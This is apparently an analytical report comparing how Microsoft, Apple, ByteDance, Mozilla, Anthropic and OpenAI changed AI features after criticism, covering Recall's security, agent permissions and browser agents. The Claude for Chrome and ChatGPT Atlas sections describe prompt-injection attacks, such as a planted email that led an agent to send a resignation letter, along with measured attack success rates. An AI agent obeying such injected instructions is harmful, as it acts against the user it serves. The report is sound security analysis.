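The app that displays the history has to run outside the enclave. When the owner searches for, say, a letter from the bank, they look at the camera, the enclave decrypts and searches the snapshots, and a background service passes the results to the app. Microsoft made the background service a "protected process", the kind Windows uses to shield antivirus software from tampering. It described the app only as "untrusted", meaning that the rest of the design does not rely on the app being secure.

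Microsoft's own attack team spent months examining the design, and an outside security company also reviewed and attacked it. Microsoft's post doesn't name the company or include its findings, so readers can't tell whether the outside review considered malware that waits for the owner to sign in.

### Press tests of the filter

Recall's filter for sensitive information was the easiest part for journalists to test. In December 2024, Avram Piltch reported in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* that Recall saved a card number he had typed into Notepad next to the words "Capital One Visa". It also saved a loan application containing a US Social Security number, and a web form he had built that explicitly asked for a card number. It did leave out the card details on the payment pages of two online shops.

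Piltch also tried to open the database and screenshots outside Recall, which researchers had managed to do that spring, but he failed. He could not judge how strong the encryption was. gHacks' *The revised Recall on Windows 11 is still recording information* (2024) reported on his test and added that the sign-in requirement would probably keep out most malware.

The Register ran a broader test in 2025 on a Lenovo laptop and got better results. Recall left out Chrome's password manager, a bank page with account numbers on it, and most Social Security numbers. It did save the bank balance and a list of deposits. The failures depended on small details:

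- Recall left out a list of usernames and passwords in Notepad if those words appeared in the file, and saved the list if they did not.
- It saved only the first three digits of a Social Security number labelled "My SS#:", but all nine when the label was "Soc:".
- It left out a passport photo in full view and saved the photo when another window partly covered it.

Microsoft may have improved the filter between the two tests. The filter missed a home-made card form in 2024 and caught one in 2025, until the tester removed the words about payment. But the forms differed, and neither tester tried enough examples to estimate how often the filter fails. The tests show that it relies heavily on labels, which people often leave out of their own notes. Microsoft had not promised perfection and asked Insiders to report whatever the filter missed. No filter of this kind could recognise everything a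 person might want to hide, such as a visit to a clinic's website.

Both testers also opened Recall with a PIN instead of a face, even from a second computer through remote-access software. A PIN is much easier to learn than a face is to copy, especially for someone who lives with the owner. *Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) showed that an attacker in possession of certain PCs could find a four-digit PIN in 40 hours. The PIN is therefore the weakest part of the sign-in, but it is of little use to a remote attacker who has only managed to install malware, which is the situation Hagenah's second test examined.

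### Reading Recall after the owner unlocks it

In March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that software running as the user could copy everything Recall had captured, once the owner had unlocked it with Windows Hello. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that the weakness is in the app that shows the timeline, which receives decrypted pictures and text but lacks the protections around the rest of Recall. Other software in the same user account can therefore copy them without administrator rights. Hagenah had not broken the encryption or the enclave, which he called "rock solid".

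The malware has to wait for the owner to open Recall, or get the owner to respond to a genuine Windows sign-in prompt. It can then take far more than the owner asked to see, so someone who unlocks Recall to find one bank letter may expose months of history. Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reported that the access could last long after the owner had stopped using Recall, so the time-out may help less than Microsoft's description suggests.

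Beaumont had reached a similar conclusion by March 11. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), he posted that an ordinary program could read the database, that no security software had raised an alert, and that the database contained undisclosed fields that track what the user does. Hagenah's result is stronger evidence because it came with source code that others could run, whereas Beaumont's short post did not explain his method.

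Hagenah also reported that software could delete the Recall database, read some information about it and obtain recent screenshots without a Windows Hello sign-in. Access to the screenshots could be more serious than his main finding because the owner would not need to unlock anything. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement that the enclave decrypts nothing without Windows Hello, and neither iTnews nor Windows Central explains how both can be true. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026) reported that he was withholding details of some flaws until Microsoft fixed them.

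Relatively few people were at risk, because under 10 percent of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, according to GeekWire, and their owners still had to turn it on. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's security office had already strongly urged administrators there to disable Recall, citing unacceptable security, legal and privacy problems. GeekWire also said that criminals had written code to steal Recall screenshots, but it named no victim and cited only a technical overview by Beaumont. Hagenah called targeted spying a realistic near-term risk and said he had published his tool so that security companies could learn to detect the method before criminals used it.

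### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft closed Hagenah's case on April 3, four weeks after he reported it, and classified the finding as "not a vulnerability". It told him the behaviour was within Recall's documented security design. PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* carried a fuller statement from Weston, who said that Hagenah's method did not bypass a security boundary or give unauthorised access to data. He added that the time-out and the limits on repeated requests reduce the harm malicious queries can do.

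Microsoft and Hagenah mostly agree about what the software does. They disagree about the threat model, meaning which attackers and failures a design is meant to withstand. Microsoft does not promise to protect Recall's displayed data from software that the signed-in user is running. Hagenah thinks "the trust boundary ends too early" and that Microsoft should protect the data from such software, because most malware runs that way.

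Microsoft's position is defensible. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Windows deliberately lets programs interact, and that antivirus software depends on this. Malware in the user's account can already open the user's documents, so it would be odd to call every app that displays private data defective. A second Thurrott article, *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*, took Microsoft's side on these grounds. It argued that Recall works exactly as the company had described and that people worried about it would never turn it on.

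Tech Brew points out that a normal exchange between programs involves one password or one file, while Recall exposes a running record of everything the person has done on the computer. Much of that record would not otherwise exist, because people don't usually keep copies of the messages they read or the pages they visit. Malware can therefore steal more from a computer that uses Recall.

Microsoft's description of the design makes its reply harder to accept. The September 2024 post said that the sign-in and time-out restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when the owner unlocks Recall. An ordinary reader would not expect that malware to be able to copy the entire history after a single sign-in, even though "restrict" is weaker than "prevent" and the malware does now have to wait for a sign-in. The post also promised that only information requested by the user leaves the enclave, but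 Recall apparently cannot distinguish the user's requests from those that malware makes in the user's name.

Sources also disagree about how hard the problem would be to fix. PC Gamer thought a complete fix would probably mean overhauling the foundations of Windows. Hagenah told CSO Online that Microsoft could block his particular method fairly easily by adding protections to the timeline app. A lasting fix would take more work, because Microsoft would have to display the pictures inside a protected process or keep the raw data from leaving the protected area. Microsoft already protects the background service that feeds the app, so at least the smaller fix looks feasible. Its refusal seems to have been a choice about what Recall should withstand. Windows Central urged the company to publish its threat model so that users could judge that choice.

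The redesign was still a substantive change. It shut out other people with accounts on the PC, and administrators who try to read the stored files. It also ended the instant theft that Beaumont demonstrated in 2024, when malware could copy the database at any time. But his test used malware running in the owner's account, and Microsoft has delayed such malware without reliably stopping it.

### The 2026 audit of published evidence

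Chung and Badhe, the Google employees whose evidence scale ranks policy assertions lowest, also graded Recall's safeguards. Their audit rates five dimensions of privacy from level 0 to level 3. Level 0 requires positive evidence that a safeguard is missing. Level 1 means the safeguard is broad or nominal, level 2 means it was designed for the particular feature, and level 3 means it is enforced and thoroughly tested.

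| Dimension | Recall's level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting only the data needed | 1 | Users can filter out apps and websites |
| Keeping contexts apart and limiting what the system infers | 1 | The account and the enclave restrict who has access |
| Memory and retention | 2 | Microsoft documents what Recall stores and for how long |
| Control of tools and outside connections | Undetermined | The documents leave open what notice users get when Recall requests information about web pages |
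| Accountability, user choice and later changes | 1 | Microsoft has made privacy commitments specific to Recall |

These levels are based on what Microsoft has published, and Chung and Badhe state that they do not measure protection. Apple's Private Cloud Compute got the same five results as Recall, but that doesn't mean the two are equally private. Private Cloud Compute handles requests on Apple's servers and is designed to keep nothing afterwards, whereas Recall is designed to store data. Both reached level 2 for retention because their makers had documented their policies, though the policies are quite different.

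No component in the audit reached level 3, because none had published the necessary test results. "Undetermined" means that evidence was missing, not that the component scored zero. For Recall, Chung and Badhe would want evidence that deleting a snapshot also deletes the extracted text, the index entries and any backups. A user who deletes a snapshot presumably expects all of these to be removed too.

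The method also could not capture Hagenah's finding. Chung and Badhe excluded press coverage and forum posts, and they used Recall's documentation as of July 24, 2026, more than three months after Microsoft had closed his case. They note that the documents on Recall mainly concern other users of the PC and its administrators. They treat malware running with ordinary permissions as a separate class of attacker, and a good result against one class does not carry over to another. Microsoft's documents therefore give the least coverage to the type of attacker central to its dispute with Hagenah.

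Chung and Badhe's employer competes with Microsoft, but they also audited a Google component and gave it no higher level than Recall on any dimension. A more serious weakness is that one of the two people who checked the method had designed it, and the other was a colleague. The two agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those items were in dimensions where every product got the same result, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the method than it appears.

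### App makers block Recall

Some app makers blocked Recall themselves instead of waiting for Microsoft to improve it. On May 21, 2025, a month after the general release, the messaging service Signal began to block screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) explained that the app sets the copy-protection flag that film services use, so its window appears blank in Recall and in every other screenshot program. Signal thus used the exemption for films, which Beaumont had complained about a year earlier, to protect private messages.

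This protects Signal messages from Hagenah's method too, because Recall never stores them. But it may stop screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight from working properly, so Signal lets users switch the protection off after a warning. It also works only on the user's own computer, and the other person in a conversation may have turned theirs off. Signal blamed Microsoft for the awkward solution, because Recall gave developers no proper way to exclude their apps, and asked for the same treatment that private browsing windows already get. Signal's help page *Screen Security* still lists the block as a default.

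In July 2025 Brave announced that its browser would label every tab as private, because Recall exempts private windows. Peter Snyder, Brave's principal privacy researcher, told The Register that the company was thinking of people such as victims of domestic violence, whose partners could find visits to support services in Recall's record. Encryption does little to protect a victim whose partner knows the PIN. The ad blocker AdGuard also introduced a block on Recall, according to Windows Central.

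These companies had a commercial reason to advertise their concern for privacy, but their changes reduced what Recall collects whether or not Recall's own filter works. The changes also show that specialists still distrusted Recall after the redesign. A user who relies on many apps would need each maker to do the same, or would have to exclude the apps one by one. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing a manual alternative that would avoid most of this work because, according to Simões in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* (2026), it abandons the monitoring model.

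### Agents and personal folders

Microsoft had put several safeguards into its Windows agents before the backlash of November 2025. The design it published on October 16, before Davuluri's November 10 post about an "agentic OS", left agents off by default and gave them separate accounts and a workspace with its own desktop. The November complaints cannot have caused these choices, though the experience with Recall may have.

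The separate account is the most important of them. Windows treats the agent like a second person using the computer. Hagenah's method depends on malware running in the owner's account, so as long as the separation holds, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction should not be able to use that method against Recall. Microsoft also said that the workspace relied on recognised security boundaries, which it would defend under its usual rules for fixing flaws. It makes no such commitment about the Recall timeline app.

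The October design was looser about files. Microsoft's post said that agents would get only the resources the user had explicitly permitted, but also that during the preview Copilot Actions would have access to common folders such as Documents and Downloads, and would need authorisation only to go beyond them. Turning on the general setting was apparently all the permission the agent needed for those folders. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quoted the November support page as saying that Windows grants agents access to read and change files in six personal folders when the setting is on.

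On December 5 Microsoft updated the page to describe consent for each agent. By default, Windows now asks the user when an agent requests files in those folders. A settings page for each agent offers three choices: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. Each choice still applies to all six folders together. Windows Latest noted that the first version of the prompt offered "Not now" where the settings page had "never".

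This may have been a new control or only a clearer description of an old one. Windows Latest called it a clarification and said the earlier page had been unclear. The site had asked Microsoft for a statement shortly before the update, which suggests that the coverage at least hastened the new wording. In its own note on the update, Microsoft doesn't mention consent and describes the update as covering support for agent connectors, which link agents to apps and system tools.

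The technical details, however, suggest that the December consent step was most likely a new control. Microsoft tied the per-agent choices to particular preview versions of Windows, which it would have had no reason to do if earlier versions already had them. Both the October post and the November page had also described access without a further prompt. Microsoft had promised finer controls in October, and it would have been hard to design, build and release this one in the 18 days after the November version of the page, so the work had probably begun before the outcry. Testing an older preview would settle whether the consent step already existed, but Windows Latest relied on the documentation and Microsoft's replies.

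The support page still lists December 5, 2025 as its latest update and describes the feature as an experimental preview. It contains both the old sentence about access to the six folders and the newer instructions on consent. Someone who reads only the old sentence could easily conclude that turning on the setting grants access to the folders.

The page also lists access that the prompts don't cover. An agent can open any folder that every signed-in user of the PC can open, and by default it can use any app installed for all users. Microsoft says an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but permanent access to six folders is none of these. If a user has chosen "always" so that an agent can sort invoices in Downloads, a hidden instruction in one of the invoices could direct it to Documents without another folder prompt. "Ask every time" is safer if people read the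 prompts.

Neither Windows Latest nor Windows Central reported an outside attempt to break the agent workspace. The agent controls are therefore at roughly the same stage as Recall's redesign in September 2024, when Microsoft had described a detailed and sensible design but outsiders had not yet tested it. Recall's enclave later held up well in outside testing, but the app next to it did not.

| Weakness | Change | Who tested it | What remains |
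|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on by default | Opt-in, with complete removal possible | Tom's Hardware was asked on its test PC whether to enable Recall | Set-up on many new PCs encourages people to enable it |
| Screen text in a readable database | Encryption, with keys in a protected enclave | Tom's Hardware could not open the files; Hagenah found the encryption and enclave sound | The timeline app receives decrypted data without the same protection |
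| Malware could copy the record at any time | Windows Hello sign-in with a time-out | Hagenah and Beaumont, 2026 | Malware running as the user can copy the record after the owner unlocks it |
| Other people using the PC could read the record | Keys tied to the owner's identity | Tom's Hardware and The Register tested the sign-in | Anyone who knows the PIN can get in, even remotely |
| Little removal of sensitive details | Filter for passwords, identity numbers and cards | Tom's Hardware, 2024; The Register, 2025 | The filter misses details that lack the expected labels |
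| No proper way for app makers to opt out | Signal and Brave built their own blocks | No outside test reported | Signal's block can interfere with accessibility tools; other apps remain exposed |
| One setting opened six folders to agents | Consent for each agent | No outside test reported | The six folders come as a set, and shared folders need no consent |

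## Comparison cases: Apple, ByteDance, Firefox and AI browsers

Comparing Windows with other products can give a rough idea of how much of a company's caution comes from public distrust, since we can't observe what Microsoft would have done without the 2024 outcry over Recall. Apple and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, faced public criticism much as Microsoft did. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, met resistance mainly from the companies whose apps its phone assistant operated. Apple also postponed a new version of Siri, and Anthropic began with a small trial of its browser agent, though no outcry over safety forced either company to do so.

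### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can summarize several iPhone notifications in a line or two. In late 2024, some of these summaries misstated the news under the name of the outlet that had sent the alerts. In one, BBC readers saw the false claim that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. The feature took no actions, so it was not agentic. The case also differs from Recall because the complaint came from a publisher, whose readers had already seen the errors.

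The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024 and got no response until January, according to its article *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this did not go far enough, and later that month Apple disabled the AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps, calling them "temporarily unavailable".

Apple brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 about six months later. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported that users could now accept or refuse summaries for each category of app, and that Apple put the news summaries in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence. Anyone who enabled the news summaries saw a bright red warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: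 "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report a bad summary. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* confirmed that the feature was included in the public release of iOS 26.

Most of this resembles the clearer labelling that Apple had offered in January and its critics had rejected. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who considered the red disclaimer the main change. Apple said it had also improved the summaries, but heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* questioned whether they were better and showed odd examples from the test version. The choice by category protects people who decline the summaries. Apple shifted the checking to everyone else, and a summary that has to be checked against the article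 saves very little time.

### Apple's delayed Siri

Apple announced a more capable, agentic Siri on June 10, 2024, three weeks after Microsoft announced Recall. The new assistant would have access to the user's "personal context", such as messages and appointments, and act for the user within and across apps. On March 7, 2025, Apple postponed it, saying that the work would take "longer than we thought" and that the company expected to deliver it "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025).

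The fuller statement in TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* doesn't mention security, privacy or public concern. A week later, a leak from internal Apple meetings gave a plainer reason for the delay. According to a report by the journalist Mark Gurman, quoted in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025), the head of Siri said the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. He also said Apple wanted to hold the features back until they were polished, even though competitors might have launched them in that state.

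Apple, unlike Microsoft, faced public pressure to release sooner. Axios noted that Apple was already late to generative AI and that the delay raised new doubts about whether it could compete. Apple delayed anyway, accepting the kind of embarrassment that Microsoft had escaped by delaying. The reliability problem was also partly a safety problem, because an assistant that fails one time in five may send a message to the wrong person. The leaked account concerns quality, but security may have been an unstated reason for the delay, since software that reads strangers' messages and then acts is an obvious target for prompt injection.

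Apple released the new Siri as a beta on September 14, 2026, 27 months after announcing it. iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026) lists personal context, awareness of what is on screen and actions in apps among the beta's features. Microsoft made Recall generally available 11 months after announcing it. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of public distrust.

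Apple also seems to have narrowed Siri's access to apps. 高 (2026), in *新豆包手机备货数十万台，AI不再硬操作头部应用* for the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported that Apple had dropped its 2024 plan for Siri to read the screen directly. Siri would instead use App Intents, a framework that lets developers choose which content and actions Siri can access. This seems to conflict with iClarified's mention of onscreen awareness, but both reports could be right if Siri now gets information about what is on the screen from the apps themselves rather than from an image of it.

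### ByteDance's phone assistant

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance released a test version of Doubao Phone Assistant, which shares a name with the company's chatbot, on ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (around $500) and sold out immediately, according to Caixin Global (2025). *豆包手机二代开售* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, put the number sold at 30,000.

The assistant read the screen as a person would and simulated taps and swipes. If a user asked for the cheapest pair of a particular shoe, the assistant would open Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo in turn, compare prices, collect coupons and put the best offer in the basket. The user only had to confirm payment. The shops did not have to agree to this. The assistant held an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software generate taps in other apps and normally requires the phone maker's signature.

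The next day, WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, started logging out some people who had used the assistant with it, according to the chronology in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (符, 2026). WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security checks had probably been triggered. Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* that banking apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, were also said to be blocking the assistant. The restrictions soon extended to the Alibaba group's Taobao and its payment app Alipay, and to Tencent's game Honor of Kings.

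ByteDance withdrew the assistant's control of WeChat on December 3. Two days later, it announced limits on using the assistant for financial apps, some games and automatically collecting points or rewards (每日新闻摘录, *豆包手机助手，调整AI操作手机能力*, 2026). It denied intruding on anyone's privacy. According to DoNews' dated list of reports, *豆包手机助手*, the company said that users had to authorise the high-risk permission and that it did not store what was on the screen.

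Ordinary users were worried too. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, mentions suspended accounts, crashing apps and privacy concerns, and Lawfare also described alarm among the Chinese public. But app makers had leverage that users lacked, since WeChat could lock out the phone's owner. Signal and Brave could only hide their windows from Recall. A phone without WeChat is hard to live with in China, so ByteDance gave way in days, whereas Microsoft had taken weeks.

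#### Safety or competition

Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, told staff that the company opposed recording users' screens and sending the recordings to the cloud, which he called extremely unsafe and irresponsible. The objection has substance, since a screenshot of a chat also exposes the other person's messages. Tencent also had a commercial reason to object, because a shopper who asks Doubao for shoes no longer sees the recommendations and advertisements in the shopping app. Both Tencent and Alibaba were building their own assistants.

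Tencent's dealings with other phone makers help to separate safety from competition as motives. 高 described an arrangement with Honor in which the phone's assistant works out what the user wants and passes the request to WeChat. WeChat then sends the message or starts the call itself and reports the result, so the assistant never sees the WeChat screen. This design would address Ma's objection regardless of who made the assistant. 虎嗅 reported that WeChat was also working with Huawei and Xiaomi but had deliberately left out ByteDance. If that is right, competition explains the exclusion better than safety does. 高 similarly wrote that the question of how AI may operate phones was mostly about power between companies and only partly about privacy.

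#### The second phone

ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on September 14, 2026, and the Nubia NaviX Ultra, the first phone to carry it, went on sale two days later from 5,999 yuan. The launch included the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), rules under which an app maker can declare whether the assistant may operate its app. According to 每日经济新闻's *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), for the first 30 days the assistant would operate third-party apps only if their makers had accepted. After that, it could also operate apps whose makers had not refused, depending on how risky ByteDance judged the apps, but it would always honor an explicit refusal.

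SAEP began as opt-in for app makers and became opt-out after a month. A large company with lawyers can easily send a refusal in that time, but a small developer may never hear of the protocol, and ByteDance would still treat its silence as permission. SAEP also depends on ByteDance honouring the declarations, and it gives the choice to the app maker, though the phone's owner is usually most at risk from a mistake.

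By October 15, 155 apps had refused, including 66 from Tencent and 23 from the Alibaba group, according to 符. According to 伯虎财经's *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026), the assistant could still call a car, book flights and hotels and work closely with Feishu, ByteDance's office software, but could not order a takeaway through Meituan, JD.com or Taobao's delivery service. Users joked that the phone was only for ByteDance apps.

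The refusals are a substantive change because an agent that can't open WeChat can't be led by a hidden instruction or an error to send messages from it. But the limits depend more on who owns an app than on how dangerous the action is. The assistant can reach private documents in ByteDance's Feishu but not those in Tencent's office apps, which are presumably just as sensitive. Security criticism of the assistant had less visible effect. When reports of a flaw circulated in February 2026, ByteDance said it had upgraded its protection but blamed rivals for exaggerating the danger.

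Before the phone went on sale, 高 reported that it would no longer operate leading apps by reading their screens and would connect only to services the apps chose to provide. Apple had reached much the same design without being locked out of anything. Google's Pixel phones have a similar framework, and 高 reported that they operate apps through the screen only for a few food delivery, grocery and taxi partners. The lockout almost certainly made ByteDance move faster, but other phone companies were already moving toward this design.

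### Firefox and the AI off switch

Mozilla's case most resembles the "agentic OS" episode in Windows, because people were angry about the direction of a product they already used. Unlike Microsoft, though, Mozilla is a mission-driven browser maker whose users often chose it to get away from larger firms. According to Lausson (2026), in *Mozilla intègre l'IA Smart Window à Firefox, en espérant ne braquer personne*, plans to build AI into the browser provoked a fierce outcry in the Firefox community around November 2025. A second wave followed in December, when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive and talked in interviews about bringing AI to Firefox.

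Mozilla promised a "kill switch" that month and shipped it on February 24, 2026, in Firefox 148. Thurrott's *Firefox 148 Arrives with AI Kill Switch* describes a settings panel where users can block translation, image descriptions in PDFs, AI tab groups, link previews and the sidebar chatbot individually, or block them all with a single control. Android Authority's *Firefox is giving users the AI tool they really want* (2026) reported that the single control also covers AI features Mozilla has not yet built. That makes it stronger than the switch in Notepad, which Microsoft had moved under a heading that doesn't mention AI.

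Looking back in August, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, called the backlash "a gut punch" and said Mozilla hurried the switch out both because of it and because he too was annoyed at AI appearing everywhere. This is unusually direct evidence that criticism changed a company's schedule, although it comes from an executive who stood to gain from looking responsive.

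In the months after the switch was released, about 1 percent of users turned AI off completely and 3 percent turned off particular features, most often those closest to generative AI. The low figures don't prove that the critics were few. They exclude people who had already left Firefox and probably those who block the browser from sending usage data, and both groups are likely to dislike AI more than average. Many other users never open a settings page. Even so, use of the switch was far lower than the volume of complaints would suggest.

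So few people used the switch that it had little direct effect on safety. Hidde, a web developer, objected more broadly that turning off AI for oneself does nothing for other people who read biased summaries or take dangerous advice from a chatbot. Pureinfotech's *Firefox makes turning off AI easy, something Edge doesn’t yet* noted that Mozilla had not walked back its AI plans, and neither had Microsoft.

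In August 2026 Mozilla launched Smart Window, an optional, separate browsing mode with a built-in assistant. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reported in late September that the beta was expanding, and listed its features as page summaries, research tools, tab grouping and memories stored on the device. The outcry had caused little delay and had not led Mozilla to remove any features, but it had led to a clear way for users to refuse them. Lausson thought Mozilla had learned to put user control first when presenting the next feature.

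### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model, Claude, read web pages, click links and fill in forms using accounts the user is already logged into. At first, only 1,000 paying subscribers could try it. This limited release did not follow a scandal over the product, though Anthropic could learn from other companies' scandals.

eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported that Anthropic had attacked its own agent in controlled experiments. Hidden instructions succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them. An agent that obeys one attack in nine is plainly unsafe for general release, and Anthropic published the figure itself. In remarks quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse, and that it wanted to learn about more kinds of attack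 before widening access.

In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its most expensive individual plan and reported new tests. In these, a program tried and combined known attack techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic wrote that a 1 percent success rate "still represents meaningful risk". In 2026 it released the extension on every paid plan, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported results from a harder test that used attacks written by professional testers.

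| Test | Model | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | Those of the original pilot | 7.6% |
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | Improved | 1.4% |
| 2026, professional attackers | Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| 2026, professional attackers | Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| 2026, professional attackers | Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Detectors and action check | 0% |
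| 2026, professional attackers | Fable 5 | Detectors and action check | 0.3% |

The detectors look for hidden instructions in what the model reads, and the action check compares each step with the user's original request before the model takes that step. With both in place, the attacks that still succeeded were all in low-severity scenarios, according to Anthropic.

In the table's second and third rows, Opus 4.5 with its best 2025 safeguards let through 1.4 percent of attacks in one test and 16.7 percent in the other. The comparison is rough because Anthropic also changed its grading and some settings, but better attackers probably account for most of the difference. A low rate describes how a product fares against a particular set of attacks, so the 2026 rates of zero may rise once attackers have studied the new defences.

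The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that sample is too small to rule out a low success rate. If the trials were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, by a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials). On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

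Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that single attempts against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. These rates do not cover attacks through other browser extensions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reported in July that outside researchers could still manipulate the assistant this way.

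With attacks less likely to work, Anthropic gave the agent more freedom. Claude used to need the user's approval for each action, but with the general release it began approving actions it judged safe, unless the user switched this off. Such a change can leave users no safer overall, because nobody is watching when an attack does work. But it may also do little harm, since people who must approve every click soon stop reading the prompts. The safety check also slightly reduces privacy, because Anthropic tells users it can keep a copy of the screenshot examined.

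Anthropic's pilot remains good evidence that a company can limit a release without first facing public criticism. Anthropic had commercial reasons to limit it, because it sells to businesses that worry about data leaks and presents itself as the careful AI company. Those reasons would also make other firms with similar customers cautious.

### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser built around ChatGPT, in October 2025. Its agent mode could view pages, click and type as the user would. Fortune (2025) reported two days after the launch that social media users were already showing successful prompt injections, including one that used a web page's buttons to place a malicious link on the user's clipboard.

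OpenAI launched Atlas with a known weakness, some safeguards to limit it, and a promise of rapid responses. In "logged out mode" the agent worked without the user's account credentials, and "Watch Mode" was meant to keep the user attentive while the agent was on sensitive sites. Because these first safeguards were there at launch, they can't have been a response to complaints about Atlas.

On December 22, two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker that the company had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success) to find weaknesses before criminals did. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one attack it found, which began with an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the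 email, followed the instruction in it and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained the next version against attacks like this, and in a repeat of the demonstration the agent flagged the instruction.

OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", comparing it to scams. This agrees with David C's view and was more candid than most product announcements. But a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks, BusinessGhana reported in *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Anthropic had published such a figure for its extension a month earlier. The headline of Nolan's (2025) *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* quotes experts who called the risks "a feature not a bug", meaning that the risks come from letting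 an agent read the open web while logged in.

### Comparing the responses

The table gives the latest documented state of each product.

| Case | Trigger | Response and delay | Kind of response | Latest documented state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | False headlines; BBC complaint, December 2024 | Suspended about a month later; returned in testing after six more | Withdrawal, then changed default and new wording | Available since iOS 26, by category and with a warning |
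| Apple's Siri | Poor reliability in Apple's own tests | Postponed March 2025, nine months after the announcement | Withdrawal | Beta since September 14, 2026 |
| Doubao Phone Assistant | Lockouts by WeChat and others, December 2025 | WeChat control withdrawn in a day, other limits in three | Reduced scope, then narrower permissions | On sale; 155 apps refused by October 2026 |
| Firefox | Outcry over AI plans, late 2025 | Off switch in February 2026, two to three months later | A way to opt out | Switch in place; Smart Window in optional beta, September 2026 |
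| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic's own attack tests | Limited from the first day, August 2025 | Staged rollout, then changed architecture | On all paid plans since 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Attacks shown within days of launch, October 2025 | Update and statement after two months | Retrained model; candid wording | Hardened version, December 2025 |

The response depended on who objected and what they could do. ByteDance gave up abilities almost at once because other companies had made them useless. The BBC could not switch off Apple's feature, but it could keep publishing stories about the errors, which led Apple to suspend the feature in about a month. Firefox users could only complain or leave, and they got a setting. Measured attack rates and deeper technical defences came mostly from companies that had studied their own agents. The main exception was Recall's encryption, which followed studies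 by outside researchers.

The withdrawals were also less permanent than they appeared. Apple brought back both of its features, and ByteDance brought back a phone. Safety depends on the form in which a feature returns. Doubao changed a lot, the news summaries changed slightly, and the change to Siri is hard to judge because the public never had the 2024 version.

### The bias from choosing famous controversies

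Most of these products are included because they were in the news, which distorts any conclusion about backlash. Reversals tend to get more coverage than cases where a company ignores its critics until they lose interest, so a sample of well-known controversies will overstate how often companies respond. For example, Microsoft's retreat over Recall is far better documented than the many AI buttons that companies kept even though people disliked them.

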